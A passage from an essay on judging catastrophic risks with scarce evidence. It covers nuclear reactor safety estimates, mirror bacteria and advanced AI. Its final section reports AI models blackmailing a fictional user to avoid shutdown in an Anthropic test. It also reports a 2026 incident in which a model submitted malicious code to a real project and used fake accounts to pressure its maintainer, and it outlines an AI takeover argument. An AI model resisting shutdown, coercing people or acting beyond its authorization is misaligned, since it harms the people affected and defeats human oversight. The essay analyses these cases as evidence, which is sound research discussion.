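$$0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.01^2 \approx 0.0011,$$

and the core melts about $1.1\times10^{-5}$ times per reactor-year, 11 times as often as before. If the pumps failed independently, adding a third would make a melted core 100 times less likely. With the shared switchboard, it reduces the risk by only about 9%. An analyst who overlooked the switchboard could do all the arithmetic correctly and still be wrong by a factor of 11 with two pumps, or 1,000 with three.

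### The 1975 estimate

Rasmussen's project took three years, 60 people and about $4 million. The new safety regulator, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published the result as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known by its report number, WASH-1400. The team analysed two plants in detail, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. Both have light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core and slow the neutrons.

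The team estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, but thought this might be wrong by a factor of 5 in either direction, a range from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000. They knew that earlier calculations for complex systems had produced failure rates too low to believe, so they worked hard to include common causes of failure, which they called the most uncertain area of the study. Where they had data on how often whole systems failed, their estimates matched it closely. They admitted that they couldn't prove they had covered every possible accident, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would change the overall risk much.

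They expected most core melts to kill nobody, because the building around the reactor would trap most of the radioactive material. They calculated that 100 reactors would cause an accident with 1,000 or more early deaths about once in a million years, and noted that a meteorite would kill that many people about as often. Such a low figure is much harder to trust than the one for core melts, as the formula by Ord and colleagues implies.

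### The Lewis review

After several years of controversy, the NRC asked a group that included both critics and defenders of the study to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) concluded that fault trees and event trees were a sound method and that the NRC should use them more. But they couldn't tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, and were certain its range of error was too narrow.

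Their most striking example concerned control rods, which stop the chain reaction. Rasmussen's team wanted the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. One rod fails about once in 10,000 times, so if the rods are independent, the answer is $10^{-12}$. If 1% of single failures come from a cause that disables all three, it is $10^{-6}$. The team didn't know which was nearer the truth, so they took the geometric mean:

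$$\sqrt{10^{-12} \times 10^{-6}} = 10^{-9}.$$

An ordinary average would have given about $5\times10^{-7}$, 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote, "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind." They thought that when data are this scarce, analysts should give only upper and lower bounds and carry the uncertainty through to the final result.

The error in the overall estimate was smaller than this example suggests. During a test in Germany, operators had found the entire emergency shutdown system of an American-designed reactor out of order. That was one such failure in 659 reactor-years. If the fault typically lasted two weeks before a monthly test revealed it, the system would be unavailable about 0.006% of the time. This is four or five times the figure in WASH-1400, which is a serious error but much smaller than a factor of 500.

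Some of the other mistakes made reactors look more dangerous than they were. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned through cables and disabled much of the emergency cooling, but the operators improvised and saved the core. The team gave little weight to such improvisation in its trees. On the other hand, it applied its results from two plants to 100 without widening the range of error. Many of the other plants lacked an automatic pump shutdown that, at Peach Bottom, made a core melt ten times less likely in one type of accident.

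One reviewer, the physicist Frank von Hippel, went further than his colleagues. He doubted in a footnote that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could establish.

The NRC disavowed the study's executive summary, which the reviewers had called a poor description of its contents. The reviewers had also said that the study's range of error was "greatly understated". *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in the journal *Nuclear Technology*, describes an industry report which concluded that the range was perhaps too narrow, but not necessarily by that much. The paper compared the estimate with several sets of operating experience, one of which included US Navy reactors. Lewis and his colleagues had already questioned whether naval experience was relevant to power stations.

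### Counting the core melts

In March 1979, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, when light-water reactors had accumulated only about 700 reactor-years of operation. If Rasmussen's estimate was right, the chance of a core melt by then was about 3%. At the pessimistic end of his range, it was 16%, so the accident cast doubt on the estimate but did not refute it.

By the time of Weinberg's later essay *Science and Its Limits*, light-water reactors had run for another 1,500 reactor-years without a core melt. He calculated that if the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of this would have been only 22%. Rasmussen now allowed for a tenfold error, which made his upper limit 1 in 2,000. Weinberg thought that experience could eventually test such figures, and that reaching the year 2000 without another core melt would strongly support that limit. Light-water reactors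 reached 2000 without one, but three melted down at Fukushima within a few days in 2011.

People who have compared the estimates with the full accident record disagree about which accidents to count. CleanTechnica's *Nuclear Power Is Not Safe* (2019) lists 11 core melts. Besides Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three at Fukushima, it includes two at Saint-Laurent in France and one each at Chapelcross in Scotland, Jaslovské Bohunice in Czechoslovakia, and the Fermi and SRE reactors in the United States. None of these six was in a light-water reactor, and in several only a small part of the fuel melted.

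*General Conclusions*, a book chapter on nuclear accidents, divides 14,400 reactor-years by 11 core melts to get a rate of about one per 1,300 reactor-years. Rose and Sweeting estimated one per 3,704. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette et al., 2012) counts three to five events, depending on whether Fukushima is counted as one event or three. The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes no complete list of accidents, which makes these disagreements harder to settle.

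More recently, Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counted 10 core melts at a rate of 1 in 1,900 reactor-years, which implies about 19,000 reactor-years in total. The IAEA listed 417 reactors in operation in July 2026, so the total should now be a little over 20,000. The table shows how much the rate depends on what we count. It assumes that light-water reactors account for roughly three quarters of all reactor-years.

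| What we count | Core melts | Reactor-years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 on the longer list | 11 | 20,000 | 1 in 1,800 |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three at Fukushima | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Light-water reactors only | 4 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,750 |
| Light-water reactors, with Fukushima as one accident | 2 | 15,000 | 1 in 7,500 |

The first row is a fair estimate of how often reactors of all kinds have melted, but it's a poor test of WASH-1400, because Rasmussen's team studied only light-water reactors. The last two rows are much better tests. The average rate per reactor should include all three Fukushima reactors, which makes it 1 in 3,750, slightly worse than the pessimistic end of the team's range.

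To test whether bad luck could explain the difference, we should count Fukushima as one accident, because the same wave hit all three reactors. Treating them as independent would repeat the mistake of multiplying the pump failure probabilities together. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, we would expect 0.75 accidents in 15,000 reactor-years, and the chance of two or more would be about 17%. Two accidents are consistent with any true rate from about 1 in 2,100 to 1 in 62,000, at 95% confidence. Rasmussen's estimate was probably too low, by a factor of about three to five, but we can't prove from the record that it was too low.

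### Have reactors become safer?

An average over 60 years may be a poor estimate for the reactors running today. Visualizing Energy points out that most core melts happened early and that many involved experimental reactors. Owners and regulators have also made many changes after accidents.

Rose and Sweeting looked for signs of such learning and found little or none, depending on which database they used. This is weak evidence against learning, because a handful of core melts can hardly reveal a trend. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, used a much larger set of accidents and incidents and found that the rate per reactor had fallen since the 1970s. They also found that a few enormous accidents dominate the losses, so the total cost may not fall even if the rate does. In their view, almost all previous studies had shown that the industry's calculations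 greatly underestimated the risk.

Near misses provide more data. Suppose an incident disables every defence but one, and the last defence fails once in 1,000 times. An analyst can count the incident as a thousandth of a core melt and add it to the fractions from other incidents. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues used this approach, mainly for Western reactors, in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*. They found major improvements since Three Mile Island and a recent core-melt rate close to the industry's calculations. This is the best evidence that modern estimates are roughly right, but it isn't fully independent of them, because the fractions come partly from the same kind of tree.

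Operating experience alone won't soon show whether the chance of a core melt is below 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Reactors have run for about 6,500 reactor-years since Fukushima without another core melt, which supports an upper limit of about 1 in 2,200 at 95% confidence. Supporting a limit of 1 in 20,000 would take 60,000 reactor-years without a core melt, or more than 140 years with 417 reactors.

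### What the trees found and what they missed

The method was more useful for finding weaknesses than for calculating the total risk. At Surry, the largest contributor to the core-melt estimate was a problem with valves that kept the reactor's high-pressure water out of weaker pipes. If the valves failed, the water could burst the pipes and also disable the emergency cooling. By 1978 the plants with this problem had dealt with it. Analysts could find the problem by tracing what would happen after the valves failed, even without an accurate overall probability.

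Rasmussen's team also found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed a lot to the risk. Lewis and his colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulation didn't reflect this. Six months later, the accident at Three Mile Island combined all three. The supply of water to the steam generators failed, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The NRC's history *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) credits the accident with rescuing the study's reputation. The study deserved this for its ranking of weaknesses, especially since the reactor at Three Mile Island was of a different make from the ones the team had analysed.

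The ranking was less reliable for events that affect a whole site. The team concluded that earthquakes and fires added very little to the risk, but the reviewers were unconvinced. At Fukushima an earthquake cut off the outside power supply, and the tsunami that followed flooded the backup generators. WASH-1400 mentioned tidal waves, but the online post *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study* warns that it's easy to find a successful prediction in a 21-volume report after the event.

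Analysts still make assumptions that can hide a common cause. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) criticizes the usual assumption that the events that start accidents are independent of safety system failures. Poor maintenance probably makes both more likely, so the calculated risk comes out too low.

The NRC later studied five plants, including Surry and Peach Bottom. By then, engineers had discovered causes of reactor failure that Rasmussen's team had barely recognized, such as leaking pump seals and unexpected links between safety systems. They had also found new ways to recover before the core melted. The NRC advised caution about any calculated core-damage rate below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, because the analysts might still have left something out.

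## Mirror bacteria: assessing an organism nobody has made

Reactor engineers could test pumps and valves separately, and later compare their estimates with real accidents. Biologists can test some of the molecules a mirror bacterium would contain, but nobody has ever made the whole organism. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued against making one in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Most of them had at first been sceptical of the danger, and a few had hoped to create mirror bacteria.

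### A glove for the other hand

A left-handed glove has the same parts as a right-handed one but doesn't fit a right hand. Many molecules come in two forms related in this way, a property chemists call chirality. With a few exceptions, all life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every chiral molecule.

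On its own, a mirror bacterium should work just as well as the ordinary bacterium it was modeled on, because the same chemistry works equally well in mirror image. In 1992 chemists made a mirror version of an HIV enzyme and found that it acted on mirror versions of its usual targets. The difference would matter when a mirror bacterium met other living things, which recognize, kill and digest bacteria with molecules that have to fit a particular shape.

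Evolution works in small steps and couldn't reverse all of a cell's molecules at once, so the absence of mirror bacteria in nature is no evidence that they would do badly on Earth. Physicists could use cosmic rays to put an upper bound on the risk from colliders, but biologists have no comparable natural experiment.

People once thought the mismatch would make mirror life safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* reports that the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis proposed in their book *Regenesis* that mirror organisms could form a separate system that wouldn't affect other life. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants for research that aimed to "design, construct, and safely deploy" mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*. Yet The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that scientists had warned in *Science*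 in 1992 that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life.

Both sides reasoned from the same incompatibility between mirror cells and ordinary life. A mirror cell would struggle to use much of what ordinary life produces, which might help contain it, but ordinary life would also struggle to attack it. Church later joined Adamala and the others in signing the 2024 warning.

### Could anyone build one, and would it be weak?

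For the feared disaster to happen, someone would have to make a hardy mirror bacterium. It would then have to escape, find food, survive immune systems and predators, spread, and withstand attempts to stop it.

Chemists can already make large mirror proteins and long strands of mirror DNA, but nobody has assembled a living cell, mirror or natural, from non-living parts. Adamala and colleagues thought mirror life was at least a decade away. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* gives an estimate of 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars. The UK Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), which summarizes a meeting of experts, describes some consensus that it is at least decades away, and leaves open whether it is possible at all. These are forecasts of research progress, so they are much less reliable than the chemistry.

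The prototype filter probably holds for the first mirror bacterium. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, expect it to be fragile and to survive only in carefully controlled laboratory conditions. But they think making it hardier would be far simpler than creating it. A feeble first version would therefore be poor evidence about later versions.

### Food

A mirror bacterium might find enough food to grow, although the most common objection is that it would starve because most sugars and amino acids in nature have the wrong handedness for it. Some nutrients have no handedness, and the gut bacterium *E. coli* can live on several of these as its only source of carbon. It can also keep growing on some carbon sources at concentrations as low as 20 micrograms per litre. According to Cooper and Sweere, soil, fresh water and animal tissue contain enough nutrients without handedness for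 some growth. Bacteria can also adapt. Some species already grow on left-handed glucose, which is rare in nature, and laboratory *E. coli* have evolved to feed on mirror images of the usual amino acids.

This is good evidence that a mirror bacterium could eat something, but it would probably grow more slowly than its ordinary competitors. Nobody knows whether the many reversed substances it would encounter would poison it. Cooper and Sweere report that the limited research so far has found toxic effects only at concentrations higher than those in nature.

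Mirror versions of photosynthetic bacteria would avoid most of the food problem, because they could live on sunlight and simple minerals. The experts at the British meeting thought these bacteria would arguably pose the greatest threat.

### Immune defences

Animals detect bacteria with receptors that fit common bacterial molecules. Immune cells also cut up bacterial proteins and display the pieces to other cells, which help produce antibodies. Experiments have shown that mirror proteins resist this cutting and don't reliably trigger antibodies. Adamala and colleagues inferred that a whole mirror bacterium would escape much of the immune response.

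To judge how serious that would be, researchers look at people born with immune defects. In one group of disorders, many of the receptors fail to trigger an immune response. In another, immune cells can't display the protein pieces. Cooper and Sweere report that at least 40% of patients with either kind of disorder die despite aggressive treatment, and they expect reversed chirality to disable more defences than either kind.

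The comparison is imperfect because these patients are fighting ordinary bacteria, many of which have toxins and special tools for invading tissue. Those tools would probably fail in mirror form. The British experts said nobody knows how much this loss would offset the advantage of escaping detection. Cooper and Sweere reply that bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin and gut without special tools, and that enough of them could do harm just by being there.

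Several defences would also remain. In *Mirror Image Biology*, a set of slides for a US workshop, Kamat (2025) listed some that don't depend on handedness, including reactive forms of oxygen that damage bacteria, but noted that they might work more slowly. Immune cells can swallow latex beads and asbestos fibres, so they might swallow mirror bacteria too. The bacterium that causes anthrax has a coat made of right-handed amino acids, and *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* describes how a vaccine based on this coat produced useful antibodies. The same article concludes that the immune system wouldn't be completely defenceless, but the stronger antibody responses, which depend on cutting up proteins, probably wouldn't occur.

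What matters is whether the remaining defences kill bacteria faster than they multiply. If the bacteria divide every $T$ hours and defences kill them at a rate $d$ per hour, the population grows at the rate

$$r = \frac{\ln 2}{T} - d.$$

Suppose they divide only once every 10 hours and defences kill 2% of them an hour (both numbers are invented). Then $r$ is about 0.05, and a single bacterium has a trillion descendants, weighing about a gram, in a little over three weeks. If defences kill 8% an hour, $r$ is negative and the infection dies out. As with neutrons in uranium, a modest change in one quantity can turn a harmless outcome into runaway growth. Nobody has measured the killing rate for a mirror bacterium, and it can't be worked out from what is known about which defences would work and which would fail.

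How the defences are connected matters a great deal. If they work side by side, a healthy one can partly make up for a failed one, but if each depends on the one before, a single failure can disable them all. Cooper and Sweere consider both possibilities and say the overall effect is hard to model because the defences interact in complex and uncertain ways.

### Predators, spread and treatment

Viruses called phages are the most common cause of death for bacteria. A phage hijacks a cell by getting it to read the phage's genes, which a mirror cell couldn't do, so the argument that phages wouldn't kill mirror bacteria is very strong. It is less certain that mirror bacteria would also escape the single-celled animals that graze on bacteria. These animals would probably have trouble detecting and digesting mirror cells, but Cooper and Sweere think they could in principle evolve to digest them.

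Researchers could still read mirror DNA after a year in pond water, while ordinary DNA lasted only a day. This shows that natural enzymes can hardly break mirror DNA down, but a living cell also has to survive drying and changes in temperature, which affect mirror and ordinary cells alike.

For the spread of a whole organism, scientists have to rely on invasive species. Most arrivals in a new place might fail, but repeated arrivals add up. If each had an independent 1% chance of taking hold, the chance that at least one of 100 would succeed is

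$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

However, if mirror bacteria can't grow in a particular lake at all, the hundredth arrival will fail for the same reason as the first. Well-known invasions are also a biased sample, because people study the species that succeeded. *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the National Academies' summary of the US workshop, reports that participants raised a similar worry about survivorship bias.

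Doctors would have some treatments. A few antibiotics have no handedness or come as a mixture of both forms, and chemists could make mirror versions of others. But antibiotics usually work together with the patient's immune system, so they might be much less effective in someone whose immune system barely detected the infection.

Protecting an ecosystem would be far harder. Scientists could release mirror phages to attack the bacteria, but the technical report published with the 2024 article concluded that this had "little realistic prospect" of preventing the harm, Hanks reports in The Debrief. A predator that eats only one kind of prey usually becomes rare when its prey does, so some prey tend to survive.

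Multiplying separate probabilities for these steps would be a mistake, because predators, human immunity and the immunity of other animals all depend on how well natural molecules can bind to mirror ones. If one of these defences fails, the others are more likely to fail too, as with the two reactor pumps that shared a switchboard.

### Where the safe tests run out

Researchers can still learn a lot without making a mirror organism. The neatest method uses symmetry. An ordinary bacterium given mirror nutrients faces exactly the same problem as a mirror bacterium given ordinary nutrients, so its growth directly tests whether a mirror bacterium could feed itself. The experiment is harmless and closely resembles the real situation, so it works as a small-scale prototype for that one step. But nobody can make a mirror-image mouse or pond, so the method doesn't extend to the steps that matter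 most.

| Step | Test without a mirror organism | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Food | Grow ordinary bacteria on mirror nutrients | Growth in soil or blood, among competitors |
| Immune escape | Expose animals or lab-grown tissue to mirror molecules | The response to a living cell that multiplies |
| Predators | Check whether they can detect and digest mirror molecules | Whether they could control a whole population |
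| Spread | Model it on invasive species | How far a mirror organism resembles them |
| Treatment | Test drugs on mirror copies of their targets | Whether patients would recover |

Tests like these provide component evidence, as Fermi's measurements on graphite did. But Fermi also had a reliable theory for combining his results, and biologists have no comparable theory of how an immune system or an ecosystem would respond to a mirror cell.

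Someone would have to infect an animal with a living mirror bacterium to settle the matter. A strain that needed an artificial nutrient would be safer, but if it couldn't grow in the animal, researchers would learn little about a strain that could. A hardy strain would be more informative and far more dangerous. Even the most secure laboratories have accidents. Cooper and Sweere cite a study that found roughly 70 human-caused exposures to high-risk pathogens worldwide between 1975 and 2016, most of them accidental, and the true number is probably higher.

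The test would also make a dangerous mirror bacterium more likely, even if the experimenter made no mistakes and found nothing alarming. Adamala and colleagues argued that once a safeguarded mirror bacterium existed, removing the safeguards would be comparatively easy, and that other people could copy the methods used to create it.

Safe tests could still weaken the case considerably by showing that one step would fail, because the disaster requires every step. But that step would have to fail for every kind of mirror bacterium that someone might make. Evidence that mirror *E. coli* would starve, for instance, would do little to rule out danger from a species that gets its energy from sunlight.

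### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Official bodies responded quickly for a technology that doesn't exist. In July 2025 a bioethics committee of UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, released a draft report recommending a precautionary global moratorium on mirror life. In February 2026 WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* described catastrophic harm as plausible and the benefits as few. In March the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" and those of individual mirror molecules low. The board wanted governments to agree on red lines well before anyone could cross them.

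Scientists also met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 and in Singapore in September 2026. According to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, the research organization RAND proposed a strategy in July 2026 to stop anyone from creating mirror life. The Carnegie Endowment describes an international group drafting policy recommendations with the same aim.

These decisions are based more on the 2024 analysis than on new measurements. The immune argument now looks a little less absolute because of the anthrax vaccine and a letter to *Science* suggesting that immune systems might recognize mirror versions of the sugars on cell surfaces. The prospects for treatment look slightly worse. *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* reports simulations in which antibiotics bind less tightly to mirror targets. Neither result is large enough to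 settle its step in the argument.

Experts still disagree about how serious the danger is. Participants at the US workshop said that significant evidence was lacking. According to the workshop summary, nobody had tested whether the body could make antibodies to a mirror cell's surface proteins. Michael Kay, one of the 2024 authors, said there was too little information to estimate the risk definitively, according to IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity*.

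The official reviews that agree are also less independent than they look. WHO relied heavily on the *Science* article. Cooper was one of its authors, and Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit set up to support discussion of these risks. The fund also asked the National Academies to hold their workshop, and two more of the article's authors attended the British meeting. These ties don't make any of the reviews wrong, but a mistake in the original analysis could easily reappear in the later ones, as with the CERN reviews that CERN's own theorists mostly wrote.

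### How biologists tested recombinant DNA

Biologists had faced a similar decision fifty years earlier, when they learned to join DNA from different species. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Other scientists worried that the bacteria might escape, settle in people's intestines and spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment.

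In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, or that would join bacterial DNA to DNA from animal viruses. The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could restart, with containment matched to the suspected risk. Low-risk experiments needed only ordinary precautions, riskier ones needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside, and a few had to wait. ORF Middle East traces the biosafety levels that laboratories now use worldwide to this meeting. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the principles into guidelines in 1976, and American biosafety oversight still rests largely on their successors, according to the National Academies' *Supporting Responsible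 Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026).

NIH scientists led by Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe then tested the worry. In a maximum-containment laboratory, they put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice very readily, into weakened *E. coli*. They fed the bacteria to some mice and injected them into others, and neither group caught the virus. Injecting the combined DNA without the bacteria didn't cause infection either when it contained a single copy of the viral DNA. When they cut the viral DNA free before injecting it, it did infect mice, so the earlier failures weren't due to damaged DNA.

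The results, published in 1979, weren't completely reassuring, because some preparations with two copies of the viral DNA joined end to end infected mice when injected, although far less readily than the virus itself. Critics also pointed out that one virus in one kind of bacterium couldn't represent every possible combination. But the researchers had deliberately chosen a very infectious virus, and splicing its DNA into bacteria had made it less dangerous. That finding, along with evidence that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* survives poorly in the human gut, helped justify relaxing the rules over the next few years.

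That approach worked because polyoma was a good stand-in. It already circulated among wild mice and wasn't known to make people ill, so an escape would have done little harm. Mice were also sensitive enough to reveal even a weak infection, so the researchers could test the whole sequence, from altered bacterium to sick animal.

Mirror bacteria have no comparable stand-in, such as a version that could infect only mice, because their reversed molecules might evade the defences of nearly every species. Researchers can repeat the early stages of the polyoma work by exposing animals to mirror molecules, but they can't safely repeat the stage in which mice received living bacteria.

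### Precaution and the cost of waiting

In both cases scientists followed a rule of precaution by acting against a serious possible harm before anyone had shown it was real. The warning about mirror bacteria passes Hansson's symmetry tests, because not making them creates no comparable route to disaster. But we still need to ask what we would lose by delaying.

The rules on recombinant DNA did hinder research, but only fairly modestly. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert wanted to clone the human insulin gene, and under the rules they had to work in a maximum-containment laboratory at Porton Down in England. After weeks of awkward work they found that contamination had led them to clone the rat gene instead. By then a rival group working with the company Genentech had made human insulin in bacteria, using a chemically built gene that was exempt from the strictest rules. The insulin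 went on sale in 1982.

Chemists might also be able to provide the benefits of mirror life without making the organism. Mirror proteins break down slowly in the body, so they could make long-lasting drugs, and mirror bacteria could be a convenient way to produce them. WHO thinks that chemical synthesis could make enough for medical needs. The British experts were less confident, and noted that chemists can't yet produce some of the most promising molecules at scale. According to *Mirror life at the crossroads*, speakers at scientific meetings in Japan said that more would be lost by not making mirror bacteria, including new drugs and materials such as mirror silk.

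Suppose, to use invented figures, that creating mirror bacteria carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that kills 1% of humanity. With 8 billion people alive, that comes to 8,000 expected deaths. If the bacteria brought forward drugs that save 10,000 lives a year by five years, they would save 50,000 people, and the ban would look like a mistake on these numbers. If chemists could supply nine-tenths of the same benefit, the bacteria would add only 5,000 lives, and the ban would be justified. So the case for precaution depends heavily on the alternatives, unless the risk is much higher than this. (The sum also ignores harm to other species and to future generations, which would favour caution.)

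A ban on making the final organism would block very little research, because nobody can make one yet. Rules that also covered the ordinary research leading up to it would block much more. The British experts warned that a ban on all mirror research could end work on useful drugs, and that limits on long mirror DNA could hold back its use for storing data. Adamala and colleagues didn't want new restrictions on most work with mirror molecules. They proposed blocking only complete sets of the components needed for a cell, and considering checks on who buys some of the ingredients. Gérard Escher, an adviser at the Geneva science-diplomacy foundation GESDA, also argued for a few narrow red lines rather than sweeping global rules, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026).

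Kevin Esvelt, who called a day's unnecessary delay to gene drives a moral catastrophe, was another of the 38 authors. The two positions are consistent, because a gene drive could save many lives and can be tested first in a localized version, whereas nobody is known to need a living mirror bacterium.

The harder problem is how a mistaken ban would end. The 1974 pause applied to experiments that scientists could resume under containment, and the polyoma results later gave them a reason to relax the rules. Adamala and colleagues would lift their ban if "compelling evidence" showed that mirror life wasn't extraordinarily dangerous, but the most direct evidence would come from the organism they want to prohibit. Safe tests could supply some of the evidence needed. If mice made strong antibodies against a range of mirror proteins, for example, the danger to mammals would look much smaller. But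 plants and insects don't make antibodies, so judging the danger to crops would take separate evidence. Nick Talbot, a plant scientist and co-author, thinks it "very likely" that a mirror bacterium could infect some plants, according to The Sainsbury Laboratory's *TSL Scientists Advise on Plant Risks of "Mirror Bacteria"*.

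## Advanced AI: do today's failures count as prototypes?

Nobody can safely make a weak mirror bacterium to see what it does. AI companies, by contrast, release a stronger model every few months, and researchers have caught many of these models misbehaving. The models resemble a long series of prototypes, except that people could switch off every one of them, and the worry is about AI that people couldn't switch off.

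Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the usual reasoning in five steps:

1. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want a machine to do.
2. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for a machine that stays switched on and gains resources, so a capable machine will probably tend to do both.
3. AI that can improve AI may quickly become far more capable than people.
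4. When people notice that it is doing something they didn't intend, it resists correction, because a machine that has been shut down or altered won't achieve its goal.
5. By then it is better than people at planning, persuasion and finding weaknesses, so they can't regain control.

### Two dismissals and a counter-charge

One could quickly dismiss the danger from advanced AI with the prototype filter. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a similar but more careful argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, because organizations adopt new tools slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. One program for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Slow adoption would give people time to find and fix such failures.

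The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, replied that the most careful institutions don't determine how fast AI is adopted. It cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and said AI had mostly reached those doctors without any decision by their hospitals.

Progress can also be gradual and still leave little time. The AI Futures Project predicts a very steep curve without sudden jumps, and there is some evidence that it is getting steeper. Zvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarizes an investigation of the AI company Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the speed, a danger that would have given two years' warning would give only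 one. METR also found that AI's own contribution to AI research probably explained most of the increase in speed.

Nothing like this has ever happened, but that is not a good reason to dismiss the danger either, because until recently no machine could have done it. Testing a thousand lumps of uranium below the critical mass would likewise not have shown that a larger lump was safe.

Sceptics answer that the alarm is itself armchair reasoning. Whenever they cite a precedent, such as the decades electricity took to spread, someone replies that AI is different. They object that the future system is described so loosely that it can differ from any precedent in whatever way the argument needs, and that no observation can count against the argument because it doesn't cover today's models. The AI Futures Project comes close to confirming this. It says its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and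 Kapoor is that it thinks AI will start improving itself within 2 to 10 years, after which their calculations about what AI can't do will no longer matter.

I think the criticism is half right. Szilard also claimed that his idea was different from everything Rutherford had considered, and he was correct, because neutrons have no charge. But such a claim is a problem when nobody can check it. Researchers can measure whether AI is speeding up AI research, as METR did, so evidence could disprove that part of the case. They can't directly observe how a far more capable system would respond to attempts to correct it. To predict that, they need today's models to be a reasonable guide, and Bensinger and Shah never agreed on whether advanced AI would be more like a bigger conventional bomb or a bomb based on new physics.

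### A test built to produce blackmail

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave several models access to the emails of a fictional user. The emails showed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair unless he called off the shutdown, in a reply quoted in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* In a similar test, an engineer was about to replace the model with another. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, Opus 4 used blackmail in 84% of runs, even when the replacement was supposed to be more capable and share its values.

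The first experiment was harmless because the victim didn't exist, but it is a poor guide to how often models blackmail people. A high rate of blackmail in it shows what a model does when researchers have left it few other options. Aengus Lynch, its lead author, told Transformer that the team had closed off the alternatives to blackmail. For example, if a model emailed the chief executive instead, they added a line saying that the chief executive was on a plane.

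In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, criticized this style of research for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions and exaggerating its conclusions. It compared the research to work in the 1970s by researchers who hoped to talk to chimpanzees and read too much into the animals' signing. Lynch defended his work by saying he had set out to make a shocking demonstration because people needed to know what the risks looked like.

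For one purpose the demonstration is enough. If someone claims that a model trained to be helpful would never threaten its user, a single counterexample refutes the claim. The artificial set-up may not even have inflated the result. In the published data, Opus 4 blackmailed the user in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in only 7% of those where it stated that it was being tested. (The runs may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the belief made the difference.)

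Other tests have found no such failures. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory, and found no confirmed case.

### The incident of July 2026

A year after AISI complained about contrived tests, one of its own tests produced a failure that nobody had set up. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its staff ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. Each model had to find protected information in a simulated computer network. AISI had left the internet connected and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, to see how much the models could do.

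The models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations across 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. Faulty instructions had made the exercise look impossible in some runs, but the model also behaved this way when the instructions were correct.

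Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) went wrong. That rate is less certain than it appears, because one agent left accounts and public messages that later agents found and used. The runs were therefore partly connected, like the three reactors at Fukushima, so we can't treat the nine failures as independent.

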